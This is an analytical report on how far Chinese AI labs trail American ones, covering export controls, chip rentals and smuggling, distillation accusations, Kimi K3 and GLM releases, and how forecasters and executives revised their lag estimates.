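Self-reports tend to be too high, and Cunningham and his co-authors consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate. Producing more code doesn't speed up research by the same factor, because experiments still take time and chips. METR (2026) adds that reports of AI's contributions to research favour the successes, and that faster progress shows up only later, in finished models.

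*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) lists large and lasting gains in compute efficiency as one sign to look for. But estimates of yearly progress range from twofold to fiftyfold, so a doubling of the pace could easily go undetected.

Cunningham and colleagues also calculated what it would take for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They estimate that making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and that efficiency has grown about as fast as research effort. Each additional point would then have to raise research productivity by at least

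1 / 6.5 ≈ 15%

The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported came after a rise of about 16 points. That makes

4<sup>1/16</sup> ≈ 1.09

or 9% a point, which is below the threshold even though the fourfold figure is probably too high. They stress that this is a rough calculation and that the effect seems to be growing.

The lag could widen well before that threshold. If each point raises researchers' productivity by 9%, compounding, the seven points in an ordinary six-month lag would make the leader's researchers about 1.8 times as productive as the follower's. This assumes that the follower has only its own models, but Chinese engineers can buy access to Claude through resellers, so they share much of the benefit from released American models. They would lose that benefit if American labs kept their best models to themselves or blocked the resellers.

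Ho thinks AI-run research could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in compute stays the same, because a richer lab can run more AI researchers. Automation also reduces the advantage China gets from its many good human researchers. As models take over more of the work, the amount of research a lab can do will depend increasingly on its chips.

It is still unclear how much the need for experiments limits algorithmic progress. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, examined four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In its main model, research labour could largely replace compute for experiments. That result changes if progress depends on experiments at frontier scale, and the data don't settle whether it does. If labour can replace compute for experiments, a Chinese lab could do more with few chips, but it would still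 need chips to run its AI researchers.

The speed-up may also come in spurts. Cunningham and his co-authors expect AI to help most with tasks that are easy to check, such as making code run faster, and the gains from some of these are limited. If a program already uses half a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed. A leader that reached such limits would slow down again, and the follower could make the same gains some months later.

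## What happened when Chinese labs' access to chips changed?

By the estimates above, a lab with a tenth of its rival's chips should trail by roughly seven to 11 months. American export rules and decisions in Beijing have changed Chinese labs' chip supply several times since 2022, which gives a rough way to check whether chips matter that much. If they do, Chinese models should come later or be weaker after each cut. This is a poor experiment because nobody knows what the labs would have done without the rules, and other things changed at the same time.

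| Date | Change in access | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US bans sales of the best AI chips to China | Nvidia designs the H800 for China; DeepSeek later trains V3 and R1 on it |
| November 2023 | US tightens the rules, which ends H800 sales | Nvidia offers the slower H20; Chinese companies rent chips abroad |
| April–August 2025 | US halts H20 sales, then allows them; Beijing warns companies off the chip | DeepSeek tries to train on Huawei chips and delays a model |
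| January 2026 | US approves the more powerful H200; Beijing holds purchases back | Labs rent more chips and buy graphics cards |
| November 2026 | US requires licences for large rentals abroad | Moonshot reportedly drops a deal in Indonesia; it and Z.ai face longer delays |

### R1 ran on chips from before the tightening

BIS, the US Commerce Department's export-control office, says the October 2022 rules aimed to limit China's ability to buy and make advanced chips. The first version covered only chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and connection speed, so Nvidia could still sell China the H800, a chip with slowed connections. The next version, which took effect on 16 November 2023 according to The National Law Review (2023), dropped the connection-speed test and so ended those sales. Nvidia responded with the H20, which computes far more slowly but has fast memory, making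 it better suited to running models than to training them.

DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s in late 2024, about a year after Nvidia had to stop selling them to China. Unless its 2,048 chips were smuggled, DeepSeek got them while the sale was still legal. R1 is therefore good evidence that the 2022 rules had a large loophole, but it doesn't help much in predicting what happens to a lab that can't get chips.

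DeepSeek thought it was short of chips, as Liang had said half a year before R1. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek said the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it had been trained with less compute. The company planned to use more, and it trained V4-Pro with about three times as much as V3, but in DeepSeek's own test V4-Pro still knew far fewer facts than Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek's explanation is plausible, even though a lab may prefer to blame its chips rather than its methods, because factual knowledge depends heavily on a model's size and the amount of text it is trained on.

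### Huawei's chips and Beijing's refusal of the H200

In August 2025, DeepSeek delayed its next model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). Government officials had encouraged the company to use them. This is the clearest known case of a Chinese lab losing time because of its chips, though the pressure to use them came from Beijing. American chips were on sale at the time, as Washington had just allowed sales of the H20 to resume after stopping them in the spring. Days before the news about DeepSeek, Beijing had warned companies not to buy the H20, citing security and quality.

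Huawei's hardware was not obviously too slow. Silicon UK's *Chinese Companies Showcase AI Advancements* reports that a few weeks earlier Huawei had shown CloudMatrix 384, a system that SemiAnalysis found better than Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 on some measures. But Huawei's system used 384 chips to Nvidia's 72, over five times as many. A training run also needs all the chips and their software to work together for weeks. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), the consultant Paul Triolo said it was still uncertain whether Huawei's systems could do this reliably, and that 2027 would be the critical year for finding out.

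DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 with code that runs on both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is moving its software from Nvidia's CUDA, the standard programming system for AI chips, to Huawei's CANN. But running a finished model on a chip is easier than training one on it. Chan, the Brookings specialist, thinks the real measure will be how well models trained entirely on Chinese chips perform.

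The hardware gap is also about to grow. According to specifications in Tom's Hardware, Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT performs 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second with 4-bit numbers. Nvidia's Rubin performs 35 × 10<sup>15</sup> in dense calculations, more than 17 times as many, and reads its memory about five times as fast.

Chinese labs could have had better chips in 2026. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States approved sales of the H200 in January, but Beijing told AI companies to hold off to protect its own chip makers. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* reports that China also blocked the chips at the border. Part of the 2026 shortage was therefore Beijing's choice, so export controls don't fully explain it. The refusal also prevented the most useful test of whether the lag shrinks when Chinese labs can buy good chips legally.

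### Renting, graphics cards and smuggling

The labs found substitutes. In 2026, Chinese firms bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards of a kind normally used for games and design, which fall just below the export limits. The Standard's *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts* adds that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered over three million more in October, at a combined list price of more than $35 billion. Smugglers supplied other chips. One network relabeled Nvidia's chips with an invented brand and moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth.

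Renting chips was the largest channel, according to 80,000 Hours. The 2023 rules banned exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" based in China, but they did not expressly cover a data centre abroad that keeps the chips and sells time on them. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) says that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips. ByteDance also runs a cluster in Norway, and Tencent rents from the American company Oracle.

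The rentals could be large enough to train a serious model. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers. At the usual eight chips per server, that would be about 2,400 chips, more than DeepSeek had used for V3.

### Which chips trained Kimi K3?

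On 22 July 2026, six days after Moonshot announced K3, White House science and technology director Michael Kratsios accused the company of breaking the export rules. He wrote that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and had used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The GB300 is a Blackwell chip, Nvidia's newest generation at the time, which the United States doesn't allow Chinese firms to buy. Neither Nvidia nor Moonshot responded to requests for comment, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026).

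Others have since repeated the claim without the word "likely". In his interview with Froman, McGuire says the White House stated that Moonshot had trained K3 on banned chips in Thailand. Kratsios presented the chips' use for training as an inference, and he did not name K3 in that sentence. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build K3. Fable 5 came out only about five weeks before K3 and was unavailable for part of that time, so its answers could have helped only with the last stages of training.

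The Information gave a different account a week later, based on people familiar with the matter. Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips* relays the report that Moonshot trained K3 partly on Blackwell chips from at least two Chinese cloud companies, because no single company had enough. Its engineers had to speed up the network between the data centres. Both accounts could be true, as a Chinese cloud company may have servers in Thailand. In both, Moonshot used Blackwell chips, which matters more for judging the controls than where the chips were.

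Such a rental was less clearly illegal than the accusation implies. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service. In November 2026, BIS took the position that renting to Chinese companies had been illegal since 2023. Buying the servers would have been a violation under either interpretation.

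Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, describes a later deal, using documents that Bloomberg obtained in November. They show Moonshot agreeing in August to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips in Qingyang, in western China, for 432 million yuan ($65 million). K3 was already out by then, so these servers can't have helped to train it. Moonshot says it has no business relationship with the servers' owner, a Beijing company whose website describes it as a distributor of drones. The owner had used the contract as security for a bank loan, so it stood to benefit from having a well-known customer. But Moonshot's name disappeared from the records after Bloomberg asked about them.

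If the price in the documents is real, it shows how scarce these chips are in China. Bloomberg estimates the rent at about 350% above the American rate, or 4.5 times as much. A lab paying that rate gets less than a quarter of the chips an American lab would get for the same money. Export controls can therefore hold a lab back even when plenty of chips get through.

### The rule on rented chips

The United States closed much of the rental route in November 2026. BIS (2026) announced a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around the export limits by using data centres in third countries. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that gives a Chinese company more than a certain amount of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that this threshold applies to one data centre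 or to several linked ones, and that an operator also needs permission to start providing that much computing power to a Chinese company with chips it already has. Most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now require a licence too, unless the customer is an American company.

The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s. DeepSeek's cluster for V3 was almost three times as large, while the 512 chips that trained R1-Zero would have been under the limit. The rule therefore affects pretraining, the long first stage on text, more than short runs of reinforcement learning. A company could probably also rent several smaller clusters that don't share work. These would be of little use for training one large model but would be enough to serve customers.

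The rule took effect on 19 November, but data centres that were already renting to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. BIS will decide applications case by case. As of early December, the rule was too recent to have cut off most existing rentals, but suppliers and labs were preparing for it. Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and Moonshot reportedly gave up a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

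The best information on delays comes from a Reuters report of 26 November, which The Business Times published as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had planned a November release for GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters. One of Reuters' anonymous sources said that the American labs' safeguards against distillation had contributed to the delay, and that the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or beyond. Tom's Hardware blamed the delay on the lack of chips alone, which goes further than Reuters did. The model missed its date within days of the rule taking effect, so the rule can't explain much of the delay so far. Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, which has a quarter as many parameters. The company claims it performs like a model with two to three trillion.

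Moonshot is more exposed because it rents the chips it trains on and prefers foreign suppliers. It has released a major model about every six months: K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. A person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters that releases could be a year or more apart if Moonshot loses all its foreign chips, and that capacity inside China could not replace them. In that case, K4 might not come out until around mid-2027.

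A longer interval would increase the lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last one. Because the lag keeps growing between releases, its average exceeds the lag at release by half the interval:

- with a release every 6 months: lag at release + 3 months
- with a release every 12 months: lag at release + 6 months

Moonshot's average lag would therefore be three months longer. If K4 turned out to be the model Moonshot had planned, just six months late, its lag at release would also be six months longer. China's overall lag would grow less than Moonshot's, because other Chinese labs release models between Moonshot's releases.

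### Did the controls fail?

After R1, many people concluded that Chinese labs had got by with little hardware. *China's Z.ai and America's Self-Defeating AI Strategy*, an August 2025 opinion piece in the Hindustan Times, cites Z.ai as further evidence. The United States had put the company on its trade blacklist in January 2025, and about six months later Z.ai released GLM-4.5, which it said needed only eight H20 chips. The article treats this as proof that Z.ai needed little hardware, but eight chips is the number needed to run one copy of the model, and training a model takes far more.

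The evidence from 2026 fits less well with the view that chips don't matter. Chinese labs spent heavily and worked hard to get American chips, which 80,000 Hours expects to make up about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. McGuire concludes that China is becoming more dependent on American technology. He and 80,000 Hours both favour strict controls, but the labs' behaviour supports them on this point. The labs would not pay several times the American price for Nvidia chips if they could do equally well with Chinese ones.

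Supporters of the controls argue instead that the controls work with a delay. In this view, Chinese labs kept up through R1 with H800s bought before the 2023 rules, and through K3 with rented chips. This fits the dates well, but the lag should then have grown as the old chips became outdated, and it mostly stayed between four and eight months. Rented chips and distillation may well explain this, but the theory is difficult to refute if its supporters can cite a new way around the controls each time China keeps up. The American lead on the Artificial Analysis index had also begun to grow by September 2026, before the new rule, so the rule can't have caused that change.

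The strongest evidence that enforcement can reduce supply comes from Malaysia, which began to require permits for exporting AI chips after Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia. Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%. That figure doesn't measure the effect on Chinese models, and the chips may have reached Chinese labs through other countries or stayed in Malaysia to be rented out.

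### Do the controls build up China's chip industry?

The opinion piece on Z.ai also predicted that the controls would push China to make its own chips and that US companies would lose the market as a result. Some of this has happened. DeepSeek and Z.ai now work closely with Huawei, and Moonshot, which has used Nvidia's chips heavily, plans to ask Chinese chip makers about training on theirs. Chan expects the performance gap to widen at first, but thinks the move to Chinese chips could make Chinese AI less vulnerable to foreign restrictions in the long run.

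The controls give Huawei customers, but supply remains the problem because they also limit how many chips it can make. The United States produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours, and customers in China reportedly wait up to six months for large servers with domestic chips. Since 2019, the American and Dutch governments have kept the best chipmaking machines out of China, and since December 2024 American rules have also banned sales of the fast memory that AI chips require. Only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips in 2026 used Chinese-made memory.

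It is also unclear how much of China's effort is a response to the controls. Beijing kept out the H200 when Washington was willing to sell it, so Beijing seems to want a domestic chip industry even if that holds back its AI labs somewhat. The controls may have convinced Beijing that American supplies are unreliable, or it may have wanted independence anyway.

### Money and customers

Chinese labs would probably have had fewer chips than American ones even without export controls, because they earn less. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Constantin (2026) points out in *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls* that the United States restricted chips but not capital, and Moonshot was considering raising $5 billion on the Hong Kong stock exchange with the help of Western banks. If Moonshot raises the money and still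 can't train K4 on time, that will be better evidence that chips are the constraint.

A chip shortage can also hurt a lab's customers before it hurts the quality of its models. Moonshot runs K3 largely on H20s and had to stop accepting new subscribers within 48 hours of the launch. In Europe it asked about clusters of 8,000 or more chips, mainly to run models and secondarily to train them. A lab that protects its training this way could keep pace with the frontier for some time while losing users and income. The lag measures only how good the models are, so it would not reflect those losses.

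The deadline of 17 February 2027 should make the effect of chips easier to see, if the United States enforces the rule and grants few licences. But Reuters' source says safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI have also slowed Moonshot, and that the company has begun to distil models from Google and Meta instead. Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's performance and credits its own architectural changes. If that is true, the loss of rented chips should account for most of any delay to K4.

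## How did forecasters and scenario authors change their estimates?

Few people who gave a numerical estimate of China's lag have publicly changed it. The clearest exception is Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese company 01.AI, whose Yi models Aschenbrenner used as examples. In early 2025, Lee told Reuters that DeepSeek had shown that China was much closer to the US than he had thought, and ahead in areas such as infrastructure software, according to OODA Loop's *DeepSeek narrows China-US AI gap to three months*.

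Other parts of the AI 2027 forecast have changed. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found the top American companies closer together than in the scenario. In April 2026, AI Futures Project (2026) brought forward the date by which it expects AI to be able to replace programmers.

| Who | When | Before | After | What the estimate covers | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
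| Kai-Fu Lee | early 2025 | 6–9 months, and behind in everything | about 3 months in some core technologies, ahead in some areas | China's lag | DeepSeek |
| Lifland and Kokotajlo | February 2026 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months | the leader's distance from its American rivals | how 2025 turned out |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | late 2029 | mid-2028 | median date when an AI company would rather lay off all its programmers than give up AI for programming | new METR data and newer models, among others |

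Only Lee changed a numerical estimate for China. His earlier estimate of the lag may have been too low, since Epoch AI put the Chinese lag at 14 months in May 2024. His new estimate is close to the 4.3 months that Ihle measured for R1, but it covers only some technologies and is an impression from someone who runs a Chinese AI company.

### The scenario authors

R1 did not lead the AI Futures Project to expect a shorter lag. One of the group's reasons was weak because it compared SemiAnalysis's $1.6 billion estimate for a whole fleet of servers with the $6 million for one training run. The group also argued, more plausibly, that DeepSeek had bought many chips before the export controls took effect and would find this harder to repeat.

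The group's forecast also depended on American policy. The group estimated that export controls made compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. If the United States kept enforcing the controls poorly, it expected a slight American lead in 2027 to shrink to almost nothing by 2030. With strict enforcement, it expected a strong lead in 2027 that would last until 2035 or longer. The group assumed poor enforcement when it put the lag at three to six months.

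In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that AI had advanced at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027. They did not grade China's lag, but their finding about the gap between American companies affects China's place in the race. In the scenario, DeepCent is six months behind OpenBrain, level with some of OpenBrain's American rivals. If the leader's American rivals are instead at most two months behind, a Chinese lab with a six-month lag trails all of them. If the American leader then slowed down alone, another American company would overtake it before a Chinese lab did.

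AI Futures Project's expected dates for AI milestones moved later during 2025 and then earlier in the first months of 2026. The reasons in the table concern AI progress in general, but the changes also matter for China, because the group expects China to be in a stronger position once it makes its own advanced chips. It thinks China may do so in the early 2030s, or in the late 2030s if the United States also restricts the necessary equipment.

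Scott Alexander, another of AI 2027's authors, gave a much longer figure. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, written in late 2025, he put the American advantage in compute at tenfold and equated it to one or two years. Ten times the compute is about 3.3 doublings, so his estimate implies 3.6 to 7.2 months per doubling, compared with the Institute for Progress's 3.25. He also described China's strategy as accepting a gap of one to two years in models while putting AI to use faster than America. Alexander was converting compute into time and didn't present the figure as a correction to AI 2027. It would have been too long as an estimate of the actual lag, since DeepSeek's best model was about seven and a half months behind in December 2025.

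Alexander used the comparison to argue that chip sales affect the US lead over China far more than safety rules do. He estimated that the safety rules under discussion would add 1 to 2% to the cost of training, which would reduce a tenfold advantage to 9.8-fold. By his conversion, that would shorten the lead by three to six days. He cited a projection by the Institute for Progress that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if there were no smuggling, and ten times as much if smuggling continued. Allowing sales of advanced chips to China would cut the advantage to about twofold.

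Aschenbrenner's manuscript *Situational Awareness* was graded two years later by another writer in a forum post, also cited as *Situational Awareness* (2026). The post rates three of the manuscript's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, and four as open or too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that open models would fade, which the post considers important to the manuscript's geopolitical argument. The post doesn't show whether Aschenbrenner has changed his mind about China.

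### From forecasting a race to slowing it

In July 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published a second long scenario, *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction, so it isn't a new estimate of the lag. Its aim was not new, since the group had written in 2025 that it would be happiest if the two countries stopped racing.

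The group changed its position on secrecy. Kokotajlo wants AI companies to be transparent about "everything but the model weights", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In AI 2027, leaked methods help China stay close, and American companies try to stop the leaks. Under the new plan, Chinese labs could read about those methods openly. Several companies in several countries would advance slowly, and each side could verify the slowdown.

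In August, members of AI Futures Project added tentative proposals for slowing AI through US regulation. ChinaTalk objected that no one had yet combined this kind of work with estimates of distillation to find out how Chinese labs would respond, and tried to do so itself for two kinds of slowdown.

One is a limit on the resources American labs may use, such as compute. ChinaTalk expects this to shorten the American lead but not eliminate it, because each step in capability takes several times more compute than the last. At 3.25 months per doubling, a lab that gave up half its compute would lose about three months.

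The other is a longer wait before release. If Chinese labs gain six months by following American labs, and American labs hold back each new model for an extra six months, the balance may hardly change, because Chinese labs lose about six months of new models to learn from. This is an important objection to Aschenbrenner's view that a lead of only a few months leaves no room for caution, but it holds only if Chinese labs gain that much by following.

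### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes a scenario in which the United States tightens its chip controls, disrupts distillation and leads China by 12 to 24 months. In that scenario, American labs make a big advance in 2028, and China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic estimated the actual American lead in May 2026 as "at least several months" and called such estimates uncertain.

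In the other scenario, Washington fails to act or loosens the controls, and Chinese models are a few months behind in 2028. Anthropic calls this "neck-and-neck", although the gap is close to the one in 2026. Anthropic's introduction also describes China "even overtaking America", but that doesn't happen in the scenario, where China gains its advantage by deploying slightly weaker models faster in its economy and armed forces.

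Even under those policies, the longer lead would take time to appear. Suppose China was seven months behind in mid-May 2026, about 20 months before the start of 2028:

- For a lead of 12 months by then, Chinese labs would have to make only 15 months' worth of American progress in those 20 months.
- For a lead of 24 months, they could make only three months' worth.

The shorter lead is plausible because it is slightly below the Institute for Progress's estimates of China's lag without distillation. Chinese progress would have to almost stop for the lead to reach 24 months by the start of 2028. Even for it to reach 24 months by the end of that year, Chinese labs would have to progress at less than half the American pace from May 2026 onward.

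Anthropic gives two reasons why the lead might keep growing. It cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also expects AI to do more of the AI research, so a lab with more chips can discover more methods.

In the scenarios, Anthropic gives distillation more weight in explaining China's progress than it did before. Amodei's essay of January 2025 was mainly about chips. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic that December, still called access to chips and the tools to make them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. By May 2026, after its first report on distillation campaigns, Anthropic named distillation as one of two ways Chinese labs stay close. It still considers compute the most important ingredient, and argues that tighter chip controls would also hinder distillation,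 because a lab needs chips to train on the answers it collects.

Anthropic would benefit from the policies it proposes, which include promoting American AI abroad and restricting its Chinese competitors. This is a reason to check its numbers, and its estimate of the current lead is vaguer than most.

### Officials and executives

In January 2026, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis said Chinese models were closer to the frontier than many people had believed a year or two earlier, according to investingLive's *China only months behind US AI models, DeepMind CEO tells CNBC* (2026). He gave no earlier estimate of his own, so the remark doesn't show that he had changed his view.

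Kratsios told senators in September 2025 that the United States had a "comfortable" lead in 2020 and that the gap had begun to close significantly by 2024. He was describing a change in the lag, not a change in his opinion of it. The Star's *White House adviser calls for US to defend its AI lead* (2025) reports that he used the narrowing gap to argue for exporting American chips, algorithms and applications as a package.

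Other public estimates are also single statements. Longterm Wiki quotes one by David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time. Fox Business' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman* covers Altman's testimony to a Senate committee, and AEI's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* covers Mahmood's to Congress. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, analyzed models and estimated that China would probably remain a close second overall, though its models might lead at times or in some sectors.

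| Who | Date | Estimate of China's lag |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded Future | May 2025 | 3–6 months, for models that generate text and other content |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | May 2025 | America "barely ahead", in the headline's words |
| David Sacks, White House | June 2025 | "maybe" 3–6 months |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | January 2026 | "a matter of months" |
| Chan, Brookings | April 2026 | several months or more |
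| Yusuf Mahmood, America First Policy Institute | 2026 | about 7 months |

The later estimates of the lag are slightly longer, but this is poor evidence that the lag is growing, because different people made them. Mahmood presented his estimate as the generally accepted one, and it equals Epoch AI's average since 2023.

People with opposite interests can also agree on a short lag. Alexander describes Sacks as instrumental in attempts to dismantle the export controls, while Anthropic wants to tighten them. Critics of the controls can cite a short lag as a sign that they don't work, and supporters as a sign that they have too many gaps. Knowing that China is six months behind therefore settles little about policy unless one also knows why the lag is that short.

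Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has emphasised how fast China can build. He said an American data centre takes about three years from groundbreaking to a working AI supercomputer, whereas China can build a hospital in a weekend. Nvidia lobbies to sell advanced chips to China, so Huang has a commercial interest in the debate. His comparison is also not evidence of how good Chinese models are.

### Tang Jie's two answers

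Tang Jie, co-founder of Z.ai, seems to have changed his mind within six months. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, he said China's gap with the US "may in fact be widening" because American companies had many unreleased models. Speakers there put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at less than 20%, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026).

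Lin Junyang, then at Alibaba, said American labs had 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese labs, which already used most of theirs to serve customers. Yao Shunyu of Tencent was more hopeful. He thought a Chinese company could be the leader in three to five years, as had happened with electric cars, but that China would first need better chipmaking, more business customers and more willingness to take risks in research.

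In June, Tang sounded much more confident. A discussion on X about his company's GLM-5.2, which someone had put seven months behind Claude, turned to when China would match Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models. Elon Musk guessed the first quarter of 2027, and Tang replied that it wouldn't take that long, according to 윤 (2026), *머스크 “中 AI, 내년 3월 미국 따라잡아”…칭화대 교수 “더 빨라*. Shen (2026), in *China to match Anthropic’s top AI model in 2026*, took his reply to mean that China would match them before the end of the year.

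Tang's two statements are compatible. In January, he was talking about the whole American lead, including unreleased models. In June, he was predicting how long Chinese labs would need to match particular models that Anthropic had already announced. Chinese labs could match those models while American labs kept moving ahead. His January remark is more credible, since a founder has little to gain from telling the public that his rivals are pulling away. Z.ai's shares rose 37% on 22 June, shortly after the exchange with Musk, although the release of GLM-5.2 had also drawn attention to the company.

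The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* presented CAISI's result for DeepSeek V4 Pro that spring as a sign that China was losing ground, as Tang had feared. But a single result can't show a trend, and this one leaves out the unreleased models that worried him.

Musk's guess implied a forward-looking lag of only seven to ten months, since Fable 5 came out in June 2026. That is close to scaling01's forecast that Chinese labs would need about 11 months to match Mythos Preview. Musk conceded that they might match Anthropic's models on benchmarks sooner, but thought matching their practical usefulness by the first quarter would be impressive. He argued that Anthropic's revenue reflected usefulness better than test scores did, and Tang acknowledged that Chinese AI was weak on revenue.

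ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* said in July that Tang might be wrong by a few months, but that Kimi K3 was getting close. In August, GLM-5.3, from Tang's own company, nearly reached the target in hacking. But even a Chinese model that fully matched Fable 5 in December 2026 would be six months behind, because Anthropic had released better models since June.
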